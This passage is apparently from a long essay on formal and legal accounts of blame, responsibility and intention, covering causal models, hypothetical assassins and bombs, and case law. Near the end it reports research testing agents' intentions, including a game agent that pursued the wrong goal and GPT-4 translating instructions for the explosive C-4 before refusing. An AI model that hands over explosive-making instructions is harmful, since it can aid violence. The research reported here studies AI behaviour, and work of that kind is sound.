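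That offence requires a serious and obvious risk of death that was reasonably foreseeable. The prosecution argued that Rose had failed, without good reason, to examine the back of the boy's eyes properly. If she had done so, the risk would have been obvious. But the Law Gazette reported that the court quashed the conviction, holding that jurors must not consider what a defendant would have known if she had done her duty. The judgment, quoted in *Rose v Regina*, describes the test as "objective and prospective".

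On this approach, a court would presumably assume the doctor knew what any competent doctor knows about the drug, but not that he knew a blood pressure reading he never took. In my example, his degree of blame would be 1/10 rather than 1/2.

The judges worried that if they decided otherwise, professionals might be guilty of manslaughter for leaving out routine eye or blood tests, according to a passage quoted by 2 Bedford Row (2017), the chambers of Rose's barrister. *Why Criminal Responsibility for Negligence Cannot Be Indirect* (2021) argues on more theoretical grounds for a similar position, that courts should assess risk relative to the evidence the defendant had. The difficulty is that an optometrist who looks at the photographs and misses the swelling may be worse off than one who never looks, even though looking is part of the job.

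The decision did not clear Rose of all wrongdoing. According to CMS's *Optometrist cleared of gross negligence manslaughter by the Court of Appeal*, her professional regulator later suspended her. In a claim for compensation, a court would need to know what a proper examination would have revealed so that it could decide whether her failure had caused the death.

### Beliefs after the event

Chockler and Halpern cite H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book *Causation in the Law*, which says that legal theories have used three epistemic states: what the person believed before acting, what the person should have believed, and what the person believes afterwards. After the patient's death, the doctor will think it more likely that the drug was dangerous, so his degree of blame will usually be higher when judged by his later beliefs.

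The difference can be large, as in an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the statistician Glenn Shafer. A farmer named Joe sprays his corn with an insecticide that raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. A cold costs the neighbour $300 in discomfort and lost work, so the expected cost of the spraying to the neighbour is $30.

Suppose the neighbour catches a cold. Of every thirty people who would catch one after the spraying, twenty would have caught it anyway. The chance that the spraying caused this cold is therefore one in three, which gives Joe a degree of blame of 1/3 and suggests damages of $100. An ordinary civil court would probably award nothing, because the neighbour would more likely than not have caught the cold without the insecticide.

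Beliefs formed after the event help establish what caused a harm, but they are a poor guide to whether someone was careless. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, the contaminated anaesthetic case, judging the hospital by what its doctors learned from the injuries would have made hindsight part of the standard of care.

### Ignorance that excuses

The doctor's degree of blame is 0 whether he never thought about side effects or considered them and wrongly decided there were none. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) uses logic rather than probability to distinguish these two states. The paper is about moral rather than legal responsibility, and it follows the philosopher Rik Peels, who uses "deep ignorance" for never having considered a truth and "disbelieving ignorance" for thinking it false. Peels holds that both can excuse a person fully, while someone who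 suspends judgement has at most a partial excuse.

In one of Peels's examples, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate. A maniac has poisoned it, but the father has no reason to suspect this. In another version, he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is open. He gives it to her anyway, thinking that the family often leaves bars half eaten. He is still to blame, though less than if he had known about the poison.

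The logic describes the father's mind by the possible situations he considers. In each of them, the statement that the chocolate might be poisoned can be true, false or neither, where "neither" means he is not thinking about it. He is excusably ignorant if the statement is in fact true but is not true in any of the other situations he considers.

The news report makes the father consider an additional situation, in which the statement is true, alongside those he already considered. He may still think the chocolate is probably safe, but he can no longer say that he had not considered poison, so he loses the full excuse. Standard logics of public announcements instead delete the situations that do not fit the news. Here that could leave the father with no other situations to consider, and the definition would then absurdly count him as ignorant of everything, including the news.

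The news does not have to be true to remove the father's excuse. If it is consistent with the facts he knows, he should take it seriously. Menlove's neighbours gave him this kind of warning when they told him his haystack might catch fire. But if the news contradicts something the father knows, he can ignore it and keep his excuse.

The distinction between deep and disbelieving ignorance once mattered in English criminal law, because the gap in the *Caldwell* test protected only people who had wrongly ruled out a risk. Kubyshkina and colleagues can describe both states of mind, but under their definition both are excuses.

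Their logic does not determine whether someone should have known better. A doctor who has never read about a drug's dangers satisfies the formula, just as the father with the chocolate does. Kubyshkina and colleagues say they presuppose Peels's further conditions, which require the ignorance to be about, for example, the person's obligations or the results of the act. Even with those conditions, a court would have to decide whether the person could reasonably have been expected to find out. Chockler and Halpern leave the same decision to the court when they let it choose the epistemic state.

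### Intention and alternatives

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave what the person intended and what else the person could have done out of their definitions. They regard President Truman as clearly responsible in part, and to blame, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly is a separate question that depends on his other options and their likely results.

We can infer something about a person's intentions from their beliefs. A child who pokes the trigger of a gun out of curiosity and kills his father may have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0. If it never occurred to him that his father might die, he cannot have intended it. But the degree of blame doesn't distinguish between aiming at a death and foreseeing it. A doctor who gives a dying patient morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing death, can have the same degree of blame as one who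 injects potassium chloride to kill. An offence that requires purpose therefore needs a separate definition of intention, which later authors have built from the same causal models.

The father who throws his child from the burning house shows why alternatives matter too. In a causal model, the fall is like Suzy's rock, and the fire, which would have killed the child a little later, is like Billy's. The father's degree of responsibility is therefore 1, or 1/2 if we have to imagine that there was no fire. His degree of blame is almost as high, because he knew that the fall would probably be fatal.

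Yet throwing the child out of the window offered the only chance of survival. Chockler and Halpern's measure is based on whether the death can be made to depend on his act, and it does not account for the act making the death slightly less likely. A measure that compared throwing the child with staying in the room would assign him no blame.

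## Two assassins and a bomb: what an agent must have believed

Throwing his child from the window was the best option open to the father in the burning house. To take account of this, a measure of responsibility has to compare what a person did with what else the person could have done. Three formal accounts make such a comparison, but they disagree about what to compare:

- Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, ask whether the person could have been less likely to cause the outcome.
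- Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask whether the person made the outcome more likely to happen.
- Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, asks first whether the person made the outcome more likely, and considers the chance of causing it only to break ties.

All three accounts usually depend on what the person thought the probabilities were before acting, and they often give the same verdict. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim, and both bullets pierce the heart at the same moment. Each assassin thought the other might lose his nerve. By firing, each made the death more likely and himself more likely to be a cause of it, so each is at fault on all three accounts. The accounts give different verdicts when a person can reduce the chance of a harm only by becoming more likely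 to cause it, or cannot change the chance of the harm at all.

### Making the outcome more likely

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with the difference that an act makes. They take the probability that the outcome follows from what the person did, and subtract the probability that it would follow from some alternative. If the result is negative, they treat it as 0. They then reduce it if the alternative would have been costly:

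degree of blameworthiness = difference in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The extra cost is how much more effort, danger or distress the alternative would have caused the person than the actual choice did. It is 0 if the alternative would have caused no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less a given extra cost reduces the blame. If there are several alternatives, the person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure among them.

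In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if a bystander does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 chance of dying. Suppose he could pull the lever without any sacrifice, but does not. Pulling it would have reduced each of the five people's chance of dying by 1 − 1 = 0, so he has no blameworthiness for their deaths. It would have reduced the sixth person's chance by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so his blameworthiness for that death is 0.8. He is therefore blameworthy only for the outcomes that the better option would have improved. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the way a prosecutor decides which outcomes to charge someone with.

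Cost also affects blameworthiness. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, but did nothing, and Tom died. The difference in probability is 1, the highest possible, but few people would blame Bob. If dying has a cost of 90, doing nothing has a cost of 0, and N is 100, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is 1 × (100 − 90)/100 = 0.1. If N is 1,000, it rises to 0.91. The result therefore depends largely on the choice of N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept is partly subjective.

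In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Hammond and Belle built the formula into a system that can learn probabilities and the value of outcomes from records of past decisions. Such records may show how much people usually sacrifice for one another, but they cannot show how much people ought to.

Learned Hand's formula for negligence also takes account of the burden of a precaution, but it includes the size of the loss too. In the earlier ship's valve example, an engineer who skips the check is clearly negligent under Hand's formula. But the chance of a fire was 1 in 10,000, so his degree of blameworthiness for it is at most 0.0001. That limit would be the same if the fire threatened a whole city, so a court could not use this number alone to decide whether a risk was worth taking.

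The measure also leaves out most reasons that might justify a harm. If someone diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, the measure counts him as fully blameworthy for the one death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that other people might call him responsible for it rather than blameworthy. The father in the burning house has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 because the death he caused is the same death he made less likely.

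As with Chockler and Halpern's measure, a court can replace the person's own beliefs with those the person should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would do this for a driver who has had several beers, thinks he is safe to drive and runs over a pedestrian. English courts reach a similar result under the *Majewski* rule on drunkenness.

### Becoming a cause

Braham and van Hees use the NESS test of causation, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. If three walkers lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger when two would have been enough, each walker fails the but-for test, because the other two could have lifted it without them. But each walker was also a necessary member of a pair that was sufficient to lift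 the tree, so all three helped to cause the rescue. Each of the two assassins is also a cause of the death, because each shot was sufficient by itself.

To be responsible for an outcome, a person must have caused it and must have had a reasonable alternative with a higher "avoidance potential". Braham and van Hees measure an action's avoidance potential by counting the combinations of other people's feasible choices in which the person would not have been a cause. Beckers restates the idea with probabilities, so that a person is responsible for an outcome he caused if he believed another available action was less likely to cause it.

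The word "reasonable" has the same role as cost in the formula for blameworthiness, but it is all or nothing. A driver who hands his car to an armed car-jacker is not responsible when the car-jacker uses it in a bank robbery and innocent people get hurt, because nobody could reasonably expect him to risk his life. Braham and van Hees similarly distinguish someone who drives a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday from someone who drives the same distance to take his wife to hospital in labour. They do not offer a theory of what is reasonable, so a court would have to supply one, as it does when it decides what a reasonable person would have done.

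Beckers objects that a person can sometimes reduce his chance of causing a harm by making the harm more likely. In his example, two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb. Call the switches red and blue. The bomb has three detonators:

- One works whenever the red switch is on.
- One works only if the red switch is on and the blue switch is off.
- One works only if the blue switch is on and the red switch is off.

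The assassin with the blue switch thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on the red one. If he turns on the blue switch, the bomb will certainly explode. But he will be a cause of the explosion only if the red switch is off, because if it is on, the detonator that depends on the red switch alone will set off the bomb. His chance of causing the explosion is therefore 0.4.

If he leaves the blue switch off, the bomb will explode only if his colleague turns on the red switch, which has a probability of 0.6. If his colleague does, two detonators will work at once, one of them only because the blue switch is off. Leaving the switch off therefore counts as a cause of the explosion, even though the other detonator would have been enough on its own.

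| Blue switch | Chance of an explosion | Chance of causing it |
|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 0.4 |
| Off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The assassin turns on the blue switch, his colleague leaves the red one off, and the bomb explodes. If he were responsible only if he had passed up an option with a lower chance of causing the explosion, he would not be responsible, because he chose the option with the lowest chance. This is plainly wrong, because he guaranteed an explosion that might not have happened. Leaving costs aside, his degree of blameworthiness is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

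The example is a good reason not to rely only on the chance of causing a harm, but its force depends on how much detail the model contains. Braham and van Hees use games in which people's choices lead to outcomes with no steps in between. In such a game, the bomb explodes if either switch is on. Turning on the blue switch is then always a cause and leaving it off never is, so their test would hold the assassin responsible after all. But Beckers has a good reason to include the steps in between, because a model without them cannot show which of two bullets killed a victim or which child's rock broke the bottle.

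### When the victim will die anyway

Suppose that each of the two assassins is certain that the other will shoot and kill the victim. Each believes that the probability of death is 1 whether or not he fires, so each has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 − 1 = 0, even though they deliberately killed someone together. The same would be true of ten marksmen in a firing squad who all have live bullets, if each is certain that the others will kill the victim. Chockler and Halpern's measure gave each marksman 1/10 rather than 0.

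Beckers calls it "an unacceptable result" that nobody should be responsible, and proposes a definition with a tie-breaker. A person who caused an outcome is responsible for it if he believed that he had an alternative that would have done either of these things:

- made the outcome less likely
- left it equally likely, but made him less likely to cause it.

Neither assassin thought he could save the victim by not shooting, but each could have reduced his own chance of causing the death from 1 to 0, so both are responsible. The assassin with the blue switch could have made the explosion less likely, so he is responsible too, and no tiebreaker is needed.

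Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight. When both assassins are certain, the degree for each is 0 + α × 1 = α.

Suppose instead that one assassin is known to be reliable and the other almost always backs out, but on this occasion both shoot. If the reliable one puts the chance of his partner shooting at 0.05, he thinks his shot raises the probability of death by 0.95. If the hesitant one puts the chance of the reliable one shooting at 0.95, he thinks his shot raises it by only 0.05. Their degrees of responsibility are therefore 0.95 + α and 0.05 + α. This agrees with experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado, in which people thought someone who acted typically was more responsible than someone who acted out of character, when either act alone would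 have been enough to cause the outcome. A court would still convict both of murder.

The tie-breaker works only when the probabilities are exactly equal. Imagine an executioner for a brutal regime who can press a button that has a 99% chance of killing a prisoner. If he refuses, a colleague will use a device that never fails. He presses the button and the prisoner dies. Because he reduced the probability of death from 1 to 0.99, he has no responsibility under the new definition, although he killed a man and could have refused.

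In a model that contains only probabilities and causes, the executioner and the father in the burning house are in the same position, because each causes a death while making it slightly less likely. Considering what each man could reasonably be expected to do helps to distinguish them. Under Braham and van Hees's account, the executioner is responsible if he could reasonably have refused to take part. The father could also have avoided causing the death by staying where he was, but nobody could reasonably expect him to leave his child to burn.

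### Frankfurt's poisoner

Philosophers have argued about a similar example since 1969, when Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, Jones poisons Smith's drink and Smith dies. Another man, Black, wanted Jones to kill Smith. If Jones had not used the poison, Black would have given him a loaded gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith.

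The poisoning is a cause of the death on Halpern's definition, because Black did not step in, and if we hold that fixed, Smith survives unless Jones poisons him. Jones's degree of blameworthiness depends on what he believed about Black. If he had never heard of Black and was sure the poison would work, it is 1, ignoring costs. If he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Black would otherwise get him to shoot Smith, it is 0.3. If he was certain that Black would, it is 0, even though he intended to kill Smith.

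Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is reasonable, and defend it by comparing Jones to a voter. If Jones votes for Smith in an election, but the army is certain to succeed in declaring Smith the winner whatever the result, it seems right that Jones has no blame for Smith's victory. They add that nobody could be certain of this, so in practice his degree of blameworthiness would be above 0.

The election is a poor comparison, because voting for a candidate is not normally wrong and poisoning someone is. The point about certainty does not help much either, because a poisoner who is 99 per cent sure that Black would step in still has a degree of blameworthiness of only 0.01, which is hardly more acceptable than 0.

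A better defence is that blameworthiness is only one of three parts of moral responsibility in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, along with causation and intention. Jones caused the death and intended it, so a court could convict him on those grounds. But they do not explain how to combine the parts, and they say that Jones's moral responsibility rises and falls with his blameworthiness.

The tie-breaker gives a more convincing answer. In a changed version of the story, Black would shoot Smith himself, and Jones knows this. Jones cannot make the death less likely, but he can avoid causing it by leaving the poison alone, so he is responsible if he uses it.

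Jones is also responsible under Braham and van Hees's test, but Beckers points out that their model counts Black as a cause of Smith's death, although Black only watched. The same problem arises in their example of an assassin who plans to shoot a victim only if a colleague has not already poisoned him. The colleague uses the poison, so the assassin never shoots. The NESS test still counts the assassin as a cause of the death, because his plan was enough to guarantee it. Braham and van Hees accept that this is wrong and suggest applying the test to what people actually did, rather than to their conditional plans.

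### Groups and recent successors

Halpern later tried to account for a group's blame when each member has little or none. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die out. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die out. Each has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0 because he thought his own restraint would change nothing.

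They solve this by first calculating the blameworthiness of the whole group. They compare what happened with what the fishermen could have arranged together, such as a system of fines, and reduce the result if coordinating would have been difficult. They then use the Shapley value to divide this blameworthiness among the members. If the two assassins could easily have agreed not to shoot, the pair's degree of blameworthiness is 1 and each man's is 1/2.

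Friedenberg and Halpern assign very little blame to fishermen who cannot coordinate because they have no language in common. That may be fair to people trying to earn a living. But by the same reasoning, two assassins from rival agencies who had no way to contact each other would also escape blame, and it is hard to see why their inability to communicate should excuse either of them for shooting.

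A 2026 successor, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also uses the Shapley value but does not account for what each agent expected the others to do. In its main example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. If they brake, one has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the other a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. Even if both had braked, they would have had a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of crashing, which leaves a responsibility of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 to divide between them.

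For the car that could stop more reliably, the calculation averages two increases in the chance of a crash. If the other car had braked, this car's failure to brake would have raised the chance from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. Given that the other car did not brake, the failure raised the chance from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8. The average is 0.64, and the same method gives 0.24 for the other car.

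This method gives each of the two assassins a responsibility of 1/2, however certain he was that the other would shoot. Its drawback is that it ignores beliefs. If people were driving the cars, it would assign the same responsibility to a driver who reasonably thought the road was dry and one who knew about the snow. Mu and Najib say in the paper that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

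Other recent work uses a stricter test, under which people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) applies this test to a man who braked for a yellow light and collided with a lorry. In the paper's model, not braking would have prevented the collision whatever the lorry driver did, but the lorry driver had no action that was sure to prevent it. Under this test, the man is responsible for the collision and the lorry driver is not, even though the man was trying to obey the law.

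Under this test neither assassin is responsible, because neither could guarantee the victim's survival. Researchers call such a case a responsibility gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) gives an example in which two factories have each stored enough of a pollutant to cause the forbidden harm alone. If they decide at the same time, nobody is responsible even when only one factory dumps its waste, because the other might have dumped its waste too.

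*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers three factories and concludes that simultaneous decisions are probably the worst arrangement for holding individuals responsible. This is useful for designing a decision procedure, but it does not help a court, which has to judge people who have already acted. A court could easily blame a factory that was the only one to dump its waste.

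### Attempts and completed crimes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call their measure of blameworthiness "purely prospective" because it depends on beliefs held before the act. They call causation "purely retrospective". The law makes a similar distinction between attempts and completed crimes. Shivpuri believed that his packages contained drugs, but they held snuff. If he also thought that nobody would receive them unless he delivered them, his degree of blameworthiness for supplying drugs is 1. Under Beckers's definition he is not responsible for supplying drugs, because responsibility requires causing the outcome, and nobody received any drugs.

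An assassin is in a similar position if his bullet passes over a victim who has already collapsed from another assassin's shot. If he thought that the other assassin might miss, he is blameworthy for the death, but he did not cause it. An English court could convict him of attempted murder, but of murder only as an accomplice.

For completed crimes, a formal account also needs a definition of causation that counts everyone it should as a cause. Beckers discusses a gang whose leader orders the others to join him in shooting a victim. They all obey and fire at once, and any one of the shots would have been fatal. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only the leader is a cause, because the death would not have happened without his decision but would have happened without the others' shots. Rosenberg and Glymour, two critics of the definition, called this result "morally intolerable".

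Beckers prefers a version of the NESS test that follows the chain of causes step by step. This version also requires that some alternative act would not have led to the outcome by the same route or part of it. By this test, the gang members who obeyed also count as causes. Courts would agree, just as they treat both of the drivers who hit a pedestrian at the same moment as causes.

The parallel with attempts is less exact. A reckless driver who happens to hit nobody has some degree of blameworthiness for the death he risked, but he is not guilty of attempting to cause it. An assassin who fires and misses while certain that his partner will kill the victim has a degree of blameworthiness of 0, but he is still guilty of attempted murder because he was trying to kill.

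## The inheritance bomb: defining intention in a causal model

A formal account of responsibility needs a definition of intention, because a degree of blameworthiness doesn't tell us what a person was trying to do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain their definition with the story of Louis, whose cousin Rufus is ahead of him in line for an inheritance. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Suppose he knows that it will kill them both, although he gains nothing from Sibella's death.

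To find out what Louis intends, we imagine that an outcome was going to happen whatever he did, and ask whether he would still have had a reason to plant the bomb. If Rufus had been about to die of a heart attack, Louis would have had no reason to plant it. If Sibella had been the one about to die, he would still have planted it to kill Rufus. He therefore intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's.

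The formal version compares expected utilities. An act's expected utility is the value of its results to the agent, averaged over the situations that the agent considers possible. A set of outcomes passes the test if:

expected utility of the act ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with those outcomes fixed as the act would have left them

The agent intends to affect the outcomes in a set that passes, provided that no smaller set within it also passes.

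Louis gets 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. Suppose he puts the chance of jail at one in ten, an expected loss of 20. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider a Louis who wants both people dead and gets 50 units for each death. For him, too, planting the bomb is worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. This table shows what staying at home would be worth to each of them:

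| Certain to happen anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither death | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's death | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's death | 0 | 50 |
| Both deaths | 100 | 100 |

When Louis wants only Rufus dead, fixing Rufus's death makes staying at home worth more than 80. When he wants both dead, fixing one death is not enough, because he would still plant the bomb to cause the other. Under a test that fixed one outcome at a time, neither death would count as intended. The test must fix both deaths together to show that he intended both. But the set of fixed outcomes must also be as small as possible. Otherwise Sibella's death would count as intended even when Louis did not care about it, since fixing both deaths includes fixing Rufus's.

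The definition needs one more step, because an agent can try to affect an outcome and get the opposite of what he wanted. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a cancerous lung to save a patient, but the patient dies. The surgeon was trying to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends the result with the highest expected utility among those he thinks possible. If that result is unlikely, they prefer to say that he "hopes" for it, as when someone buys a lottery ticket. Criminal law has to treat even an unlikely result as something a person can intend, because otherwise a marksman could escape a murder conviction by shooting from far enough away that he would probably miss.

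What a person counts as intending also depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a bystander can save George, or can save Tom and Jim by ruining his new shoes, which he values slightly more than a stranger's life. He saves George. He intends only to save George if we compare this with doing nothing, but he also intends to protect his shoes if we compare it with saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include the second comparison because society would regard saving two people as the moral choice, so their definition of intention depends partly on a moral judgement.

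### Hitting and killing

On this definition, someone who pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one man on a side track does not intend the man's death. If the man had been certain to die anyway, pulling the lever would still have been worthwhile, because it would have saved the five.

In another version, the side track loops back to the main track ahead of the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People typically think pulling the lever is less permissible here. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model this version with separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies and whether the trolley stops. If the trolley were certain to hit him anyway, it would stop without anyone pulling the lever, so the person who pulls it intends to hit him. But if only his death were certain, someone would still need to pull the lever to save the five,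 so the person does not intend to kill him.

Now suppose the model has no variable for the hit, and the man's death itself stops the trolley. If his death were certain anyway, nobody would need to pull the lever, so the person who pulls it intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the answer depends on the model, and think the simpler model is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

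Philippa Foot's cave explorers, who claim they intend only to blow a man to pieces and not to kill him, could exploit the same choice of variables. Their lawyer would use one variable for the explosion and another for the death, while a prosecutor would use a single variable for both. The formal definition identifies this disagreement exactly but does not settle it.

The choice of variables can matter even when nobody is making excuses. A student works for an exam because she wants both good grades and the job that they will bring. She would still work for the grades if the job were certain, but she could stop working if the grades were certain, because the job would follow. The smallest set that passes the test contains only the grades, so the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the expected answer by adding a variable for her sense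 of accomplishment. This repair is weak because a modeller must already know the right answer to see that a variable is missing.

### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a different problem, in the rule that an agent intends the best result he thinks possible. They imagine a program that recommends videos and scores points when the viewer watches. The program gets its highest score when the viewer falls asleep with the app running, but its recommendations cannot cause this. The rule wrongly implies that the program intends the viewer to "watch" while asleep, and that it does not intend the viewer to watch the videos it chose for that purpose.

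The repair treats each situation separately. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If the mines lie to the east and a submarine receives the signal, he intentionally causes it to go east. If the signal fails and the submarine enters the minefield by chance, he does not intentionally cause that, even though he is pleased. Under the repaired definition, we fix an outcome only in certain situations, and both the set of outcomes and the set of situations must be as small as possible.

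Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the agent's decision is an actual cause of it in the agent's own causal model. The proof relies on the requirement that the set of situations in which we fix the outcome be as small as possible. This excludes any situation in which the outcome would have been the same whatever the agent did, because fixing it there would change nothing. In each remaining situation, the agent believes that a different decision would have led to a different outcome, which amounts to a but-for test applied to the agent's beliefs.

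The theorem explains a story that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm told in 1966. In recent versions, a man also called Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian is a stranger and his uncle is somewhere else, so nothing he does at the wheel affects whether his uncle dies. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but did not intentionally cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same verdict with a simpler argument. Louis would much rather have missed the pedestrian, so he did not intend to run him over at all. A court would not call this murder either, for the same reason that it would acquit the woman in Bernstein's example who runs over her intended victim on the way to buy a hatchet.

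The theorem gives a worse answer for an assassin who is certain that his partner will kill the victim. He believes that the victim will die whatever he does, so under the theorem he cannot intentionally cause the death. He must have had some reason to fire besides wanting the victim dead, such as a fee for taking part. But it would be absurd to conclude that he intended to earn the fee and not to kill the man he was aiming at.

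### Side effects in the formal definitions and in law

In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

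Under the *Model Penal Code*, Bob destroys the car knowingly. In England the prosecution does not have to prove that he intended to damage it, because recklessness is enough for criminal damage. But if he knew that someone was asleep in the car, he could face a murder charge, and jurors could find under the virtual certainty rule that he intended the death. People who design formal definitions of intention have usually counted it as a success when a definition excludes side effects. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), for example, develops a logic in which someone who intends one thing does not automatically intend everything that follows from it.

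Hal Ashton, a computer scientist, wanted a definition that agreed with the law. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applied Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test to the man who hides a bomb on an insured aircraft. The owner gets 100 units of utility from the insurance payment and 1 from going shopping instead of planting the bomb, and the deaths of those on board count as a loss. If that loss is 20, planting the bomb is worth 80 to him. Shopping would be worth:

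- 101 if the payment were certain anyway
- 81 if the explosion were certain anyway, since the payment and the deaths would follow from it
- −19 if only the deaths were certain anyway.

He therefore intends the payment and the explosion, but not the deaths. The test correctly includes the explosion, which is his means of getting the money. Courts also treat means as intended. In *R v Smith*, a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

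To cover the deaths, Ashton adds a definition of oblique intention. A person who intends one result obliquely intends a separate side effect if, by the person's own estimate, either of these probabilities is above a high threshold:

- the probability of the side effect, given the act
- the probability of the side effect, given the act and the intended result.

If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, the deaths fail the first condition. They satisfy the second, because everyone will die if the bomb explodes and the owner collects his money. This result agrees with the Law Commission's 1993 draft bill. Using probabilities also means that nobody has to prove how much the owner minded the deaths, which would be difficult. Ashton doesn't set a threshold for "virtually certain", so a court would still have to choose one.

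Under Ashton's definition, a result also does not count as obliquely intended if the person intended its opposite. Like the Law Commission's 2005 suggestion, this rule prevents a finding that the father in the burning house intended his child's death, but not a finding that he intended the child's broken legs.

### What a legal definition has to satisfy

In Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, the aim is broader. The paper lists twelve requirements for a definition that courts could apply to a computer program as well as to a person. Five limit what an agent can intend. The agent must:

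- have been free to choose another act
- have actually done something
- have been able to know about the result
- have done something capable of causing it
- have foreseen that the act could cause it.

Three more extend intention to results that the agent might deny intending. A person can intend a result that was unlikely, only a means to something else, or a nearly certain side effect. The other four concern how to judge intention. Courts should use the agent's own beliefs about causes and risks at the time of the act, and should ignore whether the plan succeeded. An intention to do something in the future also requires a commitment to doing it.

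The requirement to use the agent's own beliefs fits the law of attempts. If undercover police sell the aircraft's owner a fake bomb, his intention is the same as if it were real, just as Shivpuri's was the same as if his packages had held drugs.

Commitment is harder to apply, because many plans are conditional. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he did not intend to kill anyone, since he would have done so only if the driver had refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. A program with fixed rules for every situation also has conditional plans from the moment someone switches it on. Ashton points out that if those rules include committing a crime in some rare situation, the law of attempts might treat the program as having already begun the crime.

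Ward and colleagues discuss seven of the twelve requirements and argue that their definition meets all but one. The exception is the requirement about side effects, because they set out to define only direct intention.

### Testing conduct instead of beliefs

All these definitions depend on what the agent believes and wants, which an outsider cannot see. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the test gives the same answers as their main definition if the agent always chooses the best act available, however the environment changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

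The test works well in CoinRun, a simple video game where a player runs to the right to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing that the program would get the coin did not change what it did, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course, so it intended to collect them.

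Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. The researchers took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another trial, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept dropping hints when the user said "apple" and stopped when the user said "banana".

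One result was much less plausible. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused to translate the same text when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". GPT-4 changed its behavior once the user was certain to have this knowledge, so on a simple reading of the test, it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

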